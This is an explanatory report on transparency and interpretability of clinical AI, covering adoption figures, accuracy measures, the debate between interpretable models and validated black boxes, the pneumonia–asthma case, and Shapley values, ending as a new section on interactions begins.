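# Interpretable AI in Healthcare: What Model Transparency Must Deliver in Clinical Use

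## Clinical AI and the meanings of transparency

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes in information about a patient and returns something a doctor or nurse can act on, such as an estimated risk, a marked-up scan or a suggested diagnosis. Developers build most of it by machine learning, in which a program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit a large number of past cases reasonably well, rather than following rules written by hand. The finished system can predict well even though nobody, including its developers, can say what in a given case led to a given output. Work on interpretable AI tries to change that. Hospitals, regulators and researchers often call the goal "transparency", but they use the word for several things, and a system can have one without the others.

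### Three kinds of system

A risk score uses input variables (individual items of data) from the electronic health record, such as age, blood pressure, recent laboratory results and past diagnoses. Its output is one number, for example a 12% chance that the patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. Some risk scores are short formulas that a clinician could work out on paper, while others combine hundreds of variables in ways no person could follow. A hospital can set the software to alert staff whenever the number passes a chosen threshold.

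Risk scores are common in American hospitals. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey for the federal office that oversees health technology. They found that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI working inside the health record in 2024, up from 66% the year before. That total includes software for billing and scheduling, but about nine in ten of the hospitals with predictive AI used it to estimate risks for inpatients. Of the hospitals that belonged to a larger system, 86% had such software, compared with 37% of independent ones.

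An image reader takes in a scan or photograph as a grid of brightness values, one for each pixel. It may return the probability of a particular finding, an outline of a suspicious area, or a flag that moves the scan up the reading queue. Nearly all recent image readers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps with a very large number of weights set during training. The network computes many layers of intermediate numbers between the pixels and the answer. These numbers are called its internal activity, and none of them is labeled.

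In the UK, 75% of radiology departments used AI in 2025, up from 69% in 2024, and 58% used it to help radiologists pick out findings on scans, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, which draws on a census that every department's clinical director answered. Cancer centres mainly use AI to outline tumours and organs for radiotherapy; 81% have software for this, and an oncologist then checks the outlines. For the United States, the better figures count products. Lee and Youn found in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medical devices may go on sale there, had authorised 1,430 devices containing AI by the end of 2025, and that radiology accounted for 77.5% of those from the last three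 years. They caution that authorisation does not mean hospitals have adopted a device.

A language model takes in text and produces text. Developers train it to continue passages from a vast body of writing, then train it further to answer questions. A doctor can paste in a case history, ask what else might explain the symptoms, and get back a list of possible diagnoses with reasons. Unlike a readmission score or a fracture detector, a language model has no fixed limit on the range of questions it can be asked. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, a survey of hospital physicians, similarly notes that language models are freely available and not restricted to well-defined tasks.

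Estimates of how many doctors use AI vary with the question asked. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 39% of US physicians used AI for summaries of research and standards of care, a typical task for language models, and 17% used AI of some kind to assist with diagnosis. The survey's headline figure of 81% is much larger because it combines the 72% who had at least one AI use in their practice with the 9% who were unsure what their practice offered.

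Estimates of how many British family doctors use AI conflict. In *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, a survey of 1,005 family doctors in January 2025, 25% used generative AI (systems that produce new text or images, including language models). Of those users, 27%, or roughly 7% of the whole sample, asked it to suggest a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. The same research group reports in *Generative AI Adoption in Psychotherapy Practice Among Mental Health Professionals* that the overall share had reached 52% by 2026. But a poll of over 2,100 family doctors, in the Royal College of General Practitioners' *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work*, found only 28% using AI tools of any kind. The 2025 survey recruited doctors through a marketing platform for clinicians, which may attract people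 comfortable with new software. It seems safest to say that between a quarter and a half of British family doctors now use these tools, and that a much smaller share asks them diagnostic questions.

Device regulators have authorised few of these language models. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) found no sign that the FDA had authorised any device built on generative AI. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a law firm's commentary, describes a partial exception. In December 2025 the agency cleared a diabetes app in which a language model talks with the patient while a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose. A US doctor who asks a general chatbot about a difficult case is therefore almost certainly using a product that the FDA has not authorised for that purpose.

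### What accuracy figures mean

Almost any discussion of whether a clinical model works uses sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Both are defined by whether the patient has the disease, which the clinician doesn't yet know. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, so it starts from the alert instead.

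Positive predictive value depends on prevalence, which is how common the disease is in the group the hospital tests. Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a hospital runs it on 1,000 patients.

| | Prevalence 2% | Prevalence 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 20 | 200 |
| Correct alerts (90% of them) | 18 | 180 |
| Patients without the disease | 980 | 800 |
| False alerts (10% of them) | 98 | 80 |
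| All alerts | 116 | 260 |
| Positive predictive value | 18/116, about 16% | 180/260, about 69% |

The general formula, with every quantity written as a fraction between 0 and 1, is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The model is identical in the two columns. At 2% prevalence there are simply so many healthy patients that a tenth of them outnumber all the sick ones, and about five alerts in six are false. A developer who measured 69% in a specialist clinic, where many patients have the disease, has given a general ward very little idea of what its own alerts will be worth. (The reverse holds for reassurance: at 2% prevalence a negative result is right about 99.8% of the time, mostly because nearly everyone is healthy anyway.)

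Calibration is how closely a model's predicted risks match the rates at which events occur. If a predicted risk of 20% is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients who receive it will have the event. A model can rank patients perfectly from highest to lowest risk and still estimate each patient's risk at twice its true value. A model that gives every patient the average rate can be well calibrated overall, but it can't distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Calibration matters most where a guideline ties treatment to a specific risk, because a doctor who treats everyone above 10% will treat many people needlessly if patients with a predicted risk of 10% actually have a risk of 5%.

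These measures suit risk scores and image readers better than language models. Evaluators calculate sensitivity from yes-or-no answers, so before they can apply it to a paragraph of advice, they must decide what counts as a correct answer.

Any accuracy figure is also specific to the patients on whom it was measured. Distribution shift is a difference between the patients or equipment a model was trained on and those it is used with, such as an older population, a new brand of scanner, or a laboratory that changes its units. Such a shift can lower sensitivity and specificity even if prevalence stays the same.

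A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid clinical link to the disease. For example, if a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a network could learn to recognise that machine's images and appear to detect pneumonia well, as long as it is used in that hospital. Testing it on more patients from the same hospital would not expose the problem, because the cue would still predict the label.

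The person reading the output can add another error through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. A clinician who would have caught a mistake when working alone may accept it because the software's output supports it.

### Four things called transparency

If a risk score puts a ward patient's chance of needing intensive care at 30%, someone on the ward who asks for transparency might receive any of at least four things.

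One meaning of transparency is disclosure about data and testing. The developer reports what records the model was trained on, which hospitals and age groups they came from, how well the model did in tests, where it failed, and what has changed since the last version. The FDA uses the word this way when it cites increased transparency as its reason for keeping a public list of AI devices, which includes details such as each device's submission number and company. A developer can disclose all of this about a model whose workings nobody understands. Disclosure also describes the model in general, so it cannot explain why a particular patient received a score of 30%.

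An interpretable model is one whose calculation a person can read and follow directly. The ward's score might give four points for low blood oxygen, three for a fast heart rate and two for age over 75, with a table that converts the total into a risk. The clinician can add up the points, notice that the low oxygen reading came from a loose probe, and take the four points off again. No separate explanation is necessary, because the thing on the page is the model. (Reading the sum does not tell anyone whether four was the right number of points for low oxygen.)

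If the score comes from a large neural network instead, the hospital might supply a post hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces after training. For a risk score, this is often a ranking of input variables, with low oxygen at the top. For an image reader, it is often a heat map that colours the regions estimated to have mattered most. Because the explanation comes from a separate method, it can misdescribe how the model reached its output even when that output is correct. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation identifies what actually caused the output, regardless of how sensible it sounds. A heat map centred on the diseased part of a lung will satisfy most radiologists, but the network might have relied on signs that the image came from a portable machine.

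The last possibility is to examine the network's internal activity while it works. Researchers have found that certain patterns of activity, which they call features, tend to correspond to concepts a person would recognise, such as preeclampsia, a dangerous blood pressure disorder of pregnancy. Radiologists also use the word "feature" for a visible sign on a scan, and many engineers use it for an input variable. One tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites the activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. Reading features comes closer to the model's own computation than a heat map does, but it still involves judgement. A researcher chooses the name "preeclampsia" after looking at the cases where the pattern appears, and a pattern can be active without influencing the answer.

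Language models complicate this scheme. They can write out reasoning steps along with an answer, which looks like an explanation, but the same model produces both, without a separate explanation method. Doctors also want to know what literature an answer is based on. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* (Souaid, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), a small pilot at the Mayo Clinic, found that hospital clinicians' main concerns included source transparency, privacy and invented content. A citation lets a doctor check a claim against the original paper, which is valuable even if the model did not use that paper to arrive at the claim.

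### Who wants which kind, and for what decision

A developer has to decide whether a model is ready to release. A model can score well on tests by relying on a shortcut, so the developer has reason to want explanations of many outputs at once and, for a neural network, an analysis of its features. The developer is also best placed to get these, because analyzing features requires access to the network's internal activity, which a hospital that rents a model over the internet normally lacks.

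A hospital must decide whether to buy a system, where to set the alert threshold, and when to switch the system off. To make these decisions, it first needs disclosure from the supplier, and then figures from its own patients. Among the US hospitals with predictive AI that Chang and colleagues studied, 80% had models from the company that supplied their health record software, so they depend heavily on what that company chooses to reveal. Most hospitals evaluated at least some of their models, 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. Fewer evaluated all or most of them, 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias. A dedicated committee or task force was most often responsible, at 66% of these hospitals.

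That arrangement depends on the hospital having chosen the tool. In the poll by the Royal College of General Practitioners, 15% of family doctors used AI tools they had obtained themselves, and some of these doctors also used tools from their practice. A doctor who obtains a tool this way also takes on the committee's job, probably without its documents.

A clinician must decide, often within minutes, whether to act on an alert for one patient, order another test, or override it. Interpretable models and post hoc explanations are meant to support this decision, because only an account of the individual output can show that the 30% came from a loose probe. Clinicians also want assurance about the system as a whole. In the American Medical Association survey, 88% of physicians said it was important for a trusted body to validate a tool's safety and efficacy and monitor it over time.

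A regulator decides whether a product may be sold and under what conditions, largely on the basis of disclosure and test results. A 2026 FDA discussion paper on generative AI devices asks how to establish that such a device performs as intended before it reaches patients. Tests of the device's behaviour can address that question without anyone examining the model's internal workings. But whether clinicians can see the reasons for an output can also matter to a regulator. US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and the Congressional Research Service explains that one condition for this exclusion is that a professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations.

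To decide whether to accept a treatment, ask for a second opinion or challenge a refusal of care, patients need to know that software played a part and, in words they can use, what its advice was based on. A table of model weights or a list of network features would directly help very few of them. Physicians, however, ranked further requirements to disclose AI use to patients last when the American Medical Association asked them to rank seven regulatory measures by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their willingness to adopt it.

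## Why medicine might require interpretable models, and the case against

The case for requiring interpretable models in medicine rests on premises about errors, responsibility, patients' rights and the limits of testing. Even if all of these premises are true, they only support a demand for some insight into a model. A rule against black boxes requires a further argument. A black box is a model whose calculation its users cannot follow, because it is too complicated for anyone to understand or because its owner keeps it secret.

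### The premises

A medical model's errors can injure patients. If a model classifies a malignant melanoma as benign, for example, the cancer has time to spread (Raghupathi, 2026, *Explainability in Deep Learning in Healthcare and Medicine*). A model's errors can also be systematic. A tired doctor who misreads a scan usually harms one patient, but a model that is wrong about a certain kind of patient may be wrong about nearly all such patients in every hospital that uses it. Raghupathi mentions systems that underestimated the severity of kidney disease in Black patients.

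Law and professional ethics hold the licensed practitioner, not the software, responsible for clinical decisions, so the practitioner needs grounds for accepting or rejecting the software's advice. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, points out that a black box leaves its user only one choice, whether to rely on it. Those grounds matter most when the clinician knows something the model may not have used. Suppose a ward score puts a patient's risk at 30%, and a nurse has just noticed that the patient is confused. Without seeing the calculation, the nurse can't tell whether the score already counts confusion. If it does, raising the estimate would count the confusion twice, and if it doesn't, the estimate is too low.

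Patients have a claim to reasons they can contest. If a hospital refuses a patient a place on a rehabilitation programme because she lives alone, she can reply that her son has moved in, but she would not know to say so if the hospital gave her only a score of 0.31. Hildt also connects reasons to informed consent, since a doctor who understands an output can explain it to the patient. It is less clear how highly patients rank interpretability. A study of citizens' juries found participants less inclined to put it above accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

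Finally, a model can pass ordinary tests while relying on a shortcut. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a real case of the portable X-ray problem: a network built by Zech and colleagues was picking up the word "portable" in the images. Hackstadt, in *Beyond Explainability*, an opinion piece by a student intern at an ethics centre, gives another example. The company Epic sold an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and a 2021 investigation found that it relied on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a diagnostic test. An alert like that can look accurate on past records and tell doctors very little they did not know. (The investigation also found that it performed worse than the company had claimed, which independent testing can reveal without anyone looking inside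 the model.)

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that every post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation reproduced everything the original model computed, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If explanations agree with the model in 90% of cases, one in ten is wrong, and the user doesn't know which.

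A second model can match the first model's outputs while using different input variables, so matching the outputs isn't enough to explain the first model correctly. Rudin's example is a criminal risk score that uses age and past offences, both correlated with race in American data. An explanation based on race could predict the scores fairly well but would misdescribe how they are calculated.

An explanation can leave things out without being false, so the logical point does not fully hold. "The score rose mainly because of low oxygen" may be true even if it omits forty other variables. But the user still needs a way to tell a fair summary from a misleading one, and checking that the summary agrees with the model's outputs does not provide one.

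The other half of the argument is that medicine would lose little by using interpretable models. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off, particularly where the data form a table of meaningful variables. A developer can have a computer search for a short list of rules, or a points system, that minimises:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of conditions in the model

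λ sets the penalty for complexity. If λ is 0.01, the search adds a condition only if doing so cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Rudin acknowledges that such searches are computationally hard and that many organisations have nobody trained to run them.

Short models also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. Rudin makes this point about a criminal risk score with more than 130 entries. If staff mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries contains at least one mistake about 73% of the time (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 5% for a form with five.

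Rudin's evidence on accuracy comes partly from a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Accuracy improved more when the researchers read the models, noticed faults in the data and corrected them.

Newer medical results partly support her. *Interpretable and Trustworthy AI Systems for Healthcare* (Karthikeyan K, 2026) compared models on the records of over 500,000 dialysis patients using the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen one who survived. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, scored 0.857, and an older method that combines many decision trees scored 0.860. This is evidence against needing neural networks, but a large collection of trees isn't readable either.

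Karthikeyan K built a system to predict deaths in intensive care that first turned admission notes into answers to set questions, so that developers could control what information it used. It scored 0.860, against 0.882 for black boxes trained on the raw notes. It therefore put about 14 in every 100 pairs of patients in the wrong order, compared with about 12 for the black boxes. A later design, which adds up a separate, visible contribution from each piece of text, performed comparably to black boxes. On these tasks, interpretability seems to lower performance by no more than a couple of points.

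Rudin argues that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image networks without losing accuracy, but concedes that interpretability is much harder even to define for images. Radiology accounts for most of the AI devices that the FDA authorises, so this problem is unresolved for a large part of medical AI.

Rudin suggests a possible rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Even the stricter rule permits a more accurate black box, so it conflicts with the opposing view less than the title of her paper implies.

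### The case for proven accuracy

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made a well-known argument against requiring medical AI to be interpretable. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) summarises the argument before replying to it. London observes that doctors often know that a treatment works long before they know why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and it remains uncertain why lithium stabilises mood.

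London argues that where theory is that patchy, test results are a better guide than plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence, and it took a series of clinical trials to show that the theory was false. Doctors' own judgement is often opaque too. A less accurate model also harms the patients whose disease it misses or whom it sends for needless tests. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" when there is no assurance of some offsetting benefit.

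London also worries that readers of an interpretable model may mistake the associations it shows for causes. They might do so with a pneumonia model that rates asthma patients as low risk because hospitals treat them more aggressively.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argue that current explanation methods cannot justify a decision about a single patient, and that thorough validation protects patients better. Hildt calls the underlying difficulty an "interpretability gap". An explanation method marks something as important without giving the reason, so the clinician supplies one and tends to assume that it is also the model's. If a heat map highlights the base of a lung, for example, the network may have detected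 fluid there, or it may equally have detected the drain that a doctor inserted after finding the fluid.

Rudin agrees with nearly all of this criticism. In one of her illustrations, two heat maps of the same photograph look almost identical, though one shows the evidence that it contains a husky and the other the evidence that it contains a flute. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, still finds post hoc explanations unstable and insufficiently validated in clinical use. Rudin's solution is for developers to build models that need no separate explanation, while Ghassemi and colleagues would have them test the black box more thoroughly. The better advice depends on whether an equally accurate interpretable model exists for the task, and on how many of the failures that occur in practice the tests would catch.

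Hatherley and colleagues reply to London that accuracy is not the same as benefit to patients. Hildt gives the example of a neural network in Copenhagen that analysed emergency calls and detected cardiac arrest more often than dispatchers did. In a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than those who worked without it. Nobody has established why, but possible reasons are that the alerts came without explanations and that many of them were false.

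They add that clinicians' preferences matter even if they are only prejudice, because patients gain nothing from an accurate system that doctors ignore. Designers therefore have a reason to care about uptake, but uptake helps patients only when the advice doctors follow is right. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) cites experimental evidence that explanations might not make users more likely to follow a system, and might even make its wrong predictions harder to recognise.

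London's position can also accommodate much of this objection. He asks for trials that compare a system with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients, and the results of such a trial would already reflect the effect of dispatchers ignoring the alerts. The objection remains strong against accuracy figures from stored data, which are what most vendors have.

### How far the comparison with drugs holds

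*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) makes the same comparison when discussing language models. Doctors are justified in giving a drug because good studies show what it does for a specified group of patients in specified circumstances, and similar studies could justify using an AI system. Ideally, users should also know which kinds of case the system gets wrong more often, but researchers can find that out by measuring its performance, without explaining how it works. This much seems correct, since a randomised trial detects an effect whether or not anyone understands the mechanism.

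The comparison weakens when the product changes. A tablet sold next year will contain the same molecule, but a developer may have replaced the software twice by then, and a trial of the old version is only indirect evidence about the new one. Even retraining on almost the same data may produce a substantially different model. According to *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, training is so sensitive to tiny changes in the data, including the order in which the data are presented, that predicting the finished model is practically impossible.

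New patients are a problem for both drugs and software, since people in drug trials often differ from the people who later take the drug. But software also faces distribution shift from equipment and record-keeping, which probably vary more between hospitals than human bodies do. For example, an image reader might stop working when the hospital buys a new X-ray machine. If only the prevalence of the disease differs, the hospital can recalculate the positive predictive value without any insight into the model. Hatherley and colleagues' argument depends on another difference, which is that a drug acts on the body largely regardless of what the doctor thinks of it, while advice has no effect until someone acts on it.

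A defender of the comparison can answer most of this by calling for more tests at each new hospital and after each update, with continuous auditing in between. London calls for testing on varied data sets and auditing during use. Interpretable models need the same testing and auditing, because a points score that fitted patients twenty years ago may be badly calibrated today.

However, tests cover only the conditions that somebody thought to include. A developer who knows that a network relies on the word "portable" can predict that it will fail at a hospital that labels its images differently, before it is used there. Similarly, if pharmacologists know that the liver breaks a drug down, doctors can be careful with patients who have liver disease, even if the trial enrolled hardly any. The comparison with drugs therefore supports making trials the main evidence for using a system, but it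 also suggests that knowing what a model relies on can help people judge how far the trial evidence carries over to new conditions.

### Requirements that vary with the task

Several recent authors reject a single rule on explanation for all of medicine. Hildt contrasts a "Validation View", on which a sufficiently accurate and reliable tool needs no explanation, with an "Explanation View", and uses four example tools to argue that the need for explanation depends on what a tool does and where it is used. One tool imitates the recommendations of clinical ethics committees on whether to start, continue or stop a treatment. There is usually no objectively correct answer, so there is little to validate the tool against, and users need to see which values produced the recommendation. For other tools, Hildt suggests, the need for explanation may shrink once years of monitored use have shown them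 to be reliable, though she notes that this is a question for empirical research and that data are scarce.

Hildt also gives the example of a tool that helps diagnose attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in adults. Its developers combined a learned model with explicit clinical rules, and the tool referred patients to a senior psychiatrist whenever the two disagreed. The learned model alone was about 85% accurate, and the combination reached about 94 to 95% when tested at a clinic. These figures may not be strictly comparable, because the combined tool could refer hard cases instead of answering yes or no. Even so, adding rules that clinicians can read did not reduce accuracy here, and it helped staff separate straightforward cases from complex ones.

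For Raghupathi, how much explanation a system must give depends mainly on the clinical stakes. Planning cancer treatment or making a complex diagnosis requires full explanations, a sepsis warning requires a brief indication of why it fired, and scheduling software requires only performance checks. Raghupathi makes an exception for cardiac arrest, because stopping to read an explanation could delay lifesaving treatment. Hildt, also discussing cardiac arrest, thinks it worth testing whether the Copenhagen dispatchers would have used their alerts if these had come with an explanation they could understand instantly. The two positions are compatible, but stakes alone are evidently a poor guide, because the need for explanation also depends on the time available and on whether anyone can check the answer by other means.

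Researchers also disagree about whether explanations of single outputs should be used at all. Hackstadt would prioritize validation, then interpretable models, and would allow post hoc methods only for auditing a whole model. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (2025) also finds current methods unsatisfactory, but concludes that the aim should be to let physicians reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output.

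### Five tasks for transparency

It is easier to test whether a transparency method does a particular job than to settle whether medicine needs "transparency" in general. The arguments above suggest five such jobs. The sceptics' alternative for each is to test and monitor the model without looking inside it, and a transparency method has to add something to that.

1. Find wrong reliance before release. The developer needs to discover that a model uses a shortcut while there is still time to withhold it. Success would mean that investigators who have not been told where the fault lies can find it, including faults that colleagues have planted on purpose. They should then confirm the finding by changing the cue and seeing whether the output changes. A method that finds only what a test at a second hospital would have exposed anyway adds less, though it might be quicker.

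2. Let a clinician check one recommendation. Success would mean that clinicians who see the explanation accept more of the correct advice and reject more of the wrong advice than clinicians who see the output alone, in the time they really have. Greater confidence doesn't count. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) separates plausibility, which is agreement with what experts would expect, from faithfulness, and recommends measuring each independently. It also asks for clinical relevance: an explanation of a breast density rating, for instance, should focus on the dense tissue in the mammogram. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful could make this task harder, because it would lend support to wrong advice.

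3. Allow a fault to be corrected. Once someone knows that a model relies on the wrong thing, they need a way to change it. Success would mean that the output no longer depends on the faulty cue, that accuracy holds up for other patients, and that both results hold for patients who played no part in the repair. Changing one number in a points system is easy, but the developer chose the points to work together, so even there the repaired model needs fresh tests.

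4. Give reasons that somebody must answer for. *Ethical-legal implications of AI-powered healthcare in critical perspective* (2025) divides this demand into how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. Success would mean that a patient or reviewer can compare the stated reason with the medical record and dispute it, that the reason is faithful to the calculation, and that a named person or organisation has to respond and has the power to change the decision. A perfectly faithful explanation would still fail if nobody had that power.

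5. Reveal when the model's behaviour changes in use. A hospital that predicts 30-day readmissions has to wait about a month to learn how good today's predictions were. If staff could see that the model had begun to rely on different things after a software update or a change of scanner, they could investigate sooner. Success would mean a warning that comes earlier than the outcome data, helps to identify the cause, and gives so few false alarms that staff continue to pay attention to it.

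## How input variables contribute to a prediction

An additive model is probably the simplest model on which to try those five tasks, because it keeps the contribution of every input variable separate. It starts from a constant, looks up one number for each variable, and adds everything together:

log-odds of the outcome = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(oxygen level) + f₃(asthma) + ...

Each f is a curve that a person can draw, with the variable's value along the bottom and its contribution up the side. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Modellers add on this scale because a sum can come out at any size, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. A total L converts back to a risk like this:

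risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

A total of 0 means a risk of 50%, and a total of −2.2 means about 10%. Logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

### The asthma case

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that compared machine learning methods for predicting which patients with pneumonia would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method was less accurate but produced readable if-then rules. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

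The rule was a correct description of the records. Hospitals had usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than the rest. The trouble was what the project wanted the model for. A hospital that followed the rule would send asthma patients home, and they would lose the treatment that had made them look safe. Without hospital care, Caruana and colleagues say, their risk is much higher than average. (Asthma isn't quite a shortcut, because it has a real clinical link to the outcome, which the treatment had turned upside down in the data.)

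The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could repair it, for instance by retraining without the asthma patients, so asthma alone did not rule the networks out. But they worried that the networks had learned other patterns they could not see. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might then treat pregnancy as protective. The researchers therefore used logistic regression, although it was less accurate. That model had the asthma error too, but anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

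Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained additive models on one of the project's datasets, which had 46 input variables and 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. Their most accurate version also included ten terms for pairs of variables, such as age and cancer, each of which a reader can inspect as a coloured grid. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the earlier project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the reason is the same as for asthma, that these patients get more care and get it sooner.

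This is fairly good evidence that readable curves help with the first task, finding a model's mistaken reliance on a variable before release. The asthma problem was already well known by then, but nobody had told the team to look for chest pain. The chest pain finding is only a suspicion, though, and it came from people who knew how hospitals treat chest pain. The curve shows the direction of the effect, but the reader has to work out the reason for it.

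Other curves exposed problems in the data. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and when the team checked, no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The dataset recorded the heart rate of 91% of patients as zero, apparently because whoever compiled it had entered normal rates that way.

### Editing one patient's risk

Take an invented patient who is elderly, has low oxygen and has asthma.

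| Term | Original model | Asthma term removed |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Age | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Low oxygen | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Asthma | −0.6 | none |
| Total log-odds | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| Risk of death | about 25% | about 38% |

If the hospital admits everyone above 30%, the edit changes the decision. It takes seconds, and a clinician can follow every step of it.

The 38% figure may still be too low, because deleting the term treats asthma as irrelevant, and the real risk for an asthma patient at home is presumably higher. Caruana and colleagues suggest that an expert could instead redraw the term so that asthma raises the risk. The records don't contain enough data to estimate the size of that increase, because hardly any asthma patients went without intensive care, and Caruana and colleagues point out that changing patients' care just to collect cleaner data is usually unethical.

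The usual accuracy test would not help either. Patients held back for testing received the same care as those in the training data, so the model with the dangerous term would probably score slightly better on them than the repaired one. An additive model makes the third task, correcting a fault, mechanically easy, but showing that the correction is right for patients who will be treated differently requires other evidence.

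Retraining can also undo the repair. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a variable and retraining the model will shift the curves for related variables. If the model were retrained without asthma, wheezing, another of the 46 variables, might take on part of the protective effect previously attributed to asthma, which would reintroduce the error.

When people can read a model's curves, they can be drawn into guessing at causes. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain the first jump, since it can change a person's activity and health insurance, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. They also say that either jump might be noise or the effect of another variable. London worries about people who mistake a model's associations for causes, a mistake Caruana and colleagues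 were careful to avoid.

### Shapley values

Most black-box models cannot be split into a separate term for each input variable. A random forest, for example, averages the predictions of many decision trees, and a variable can matter in one branch of a tree but not in another. The Shapley value is the most popular way to divide such a model's output among its input variables despite this. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 as a way to share a group's winnings fairly among the players. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied the idea to machine learning under the name SHAP, treating the input variables as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

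The calculation imagines that someone reveals the patient's variables to the model one at a time. Before anyone reveals anything, the best guess is the model's average output. Each new variable moves the guess, and the move is that variable's contribution. But the size of the move can depend on what was already known, so the method averages over every possible order. For d variables, the Shapley value of variable i is:

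φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of variables that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of variables in S. v(S) is the model's expected output given only the values of the variables in S, so the second bracket is the change in expected output when i is added to S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the variables in which exactly those in S come before i. The values for one patient always add up to the difference between the model's output for that patient and its average output.

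Exact calculation soon becomes impractical because the number of sets doubles with each added variable. The 46 variables in the pneumonia data would give about 70 trillion sets, so software estimates the values from samples.

In an additive model, other variables make no difference to the move. Revealing asthma replaces the average asthma term with this patient's asthma term, whatever else is known, so the Shapley value is:

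φᵢ = fᵢ(patient's value) − average of fᵢ over all patients

If 10% of patients have asthma, the average term is 0.1 × (−0.6) = −0.06, and the invented patient's Shapley value for asthma is −0.6 − (−0.06) = −0.54. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) proved in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that the common version of SHAP recovers the terms of an additive model in this way even when the input variables depend on one another. A clinician who saw −0.54 next to asthma would be as likely to spot the error as one who saw the curve. Post hoc explanations can therefore be faithful, at least for additive models, which can be interpreted without them.

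Even in this simple case, the number must be read with care. A patient without asthma gets +0.06, which makes not having asthma look dangerous. In a chest clinic where half the patients have asthma, the invented patient's value shrinks to −0.30, even though the model is unchanged.

A variable's contribution also depends on the scale used. The asthma term lowers the log-odds by 0.6 for every patient with asthma, but deleting it raises the invented patient's risk by 13 percentage points and that of an asthma patient with no other contributions by only about 4. Many explanations use the probability scale. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, gives the example of a randomly chosen patient whose SHAP values sum to −0.19, which puts the predicted risk about 36% below that of the "average" patient. Together, these figures imply a risk of about 53%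 for the average patient and about 34% for this one. The guide warns that the average patient in a dataset may not resemble a typical clinical case, and that SHAP values can be unstable for patients close to a decision boundary.

### Interactions and correlated variables

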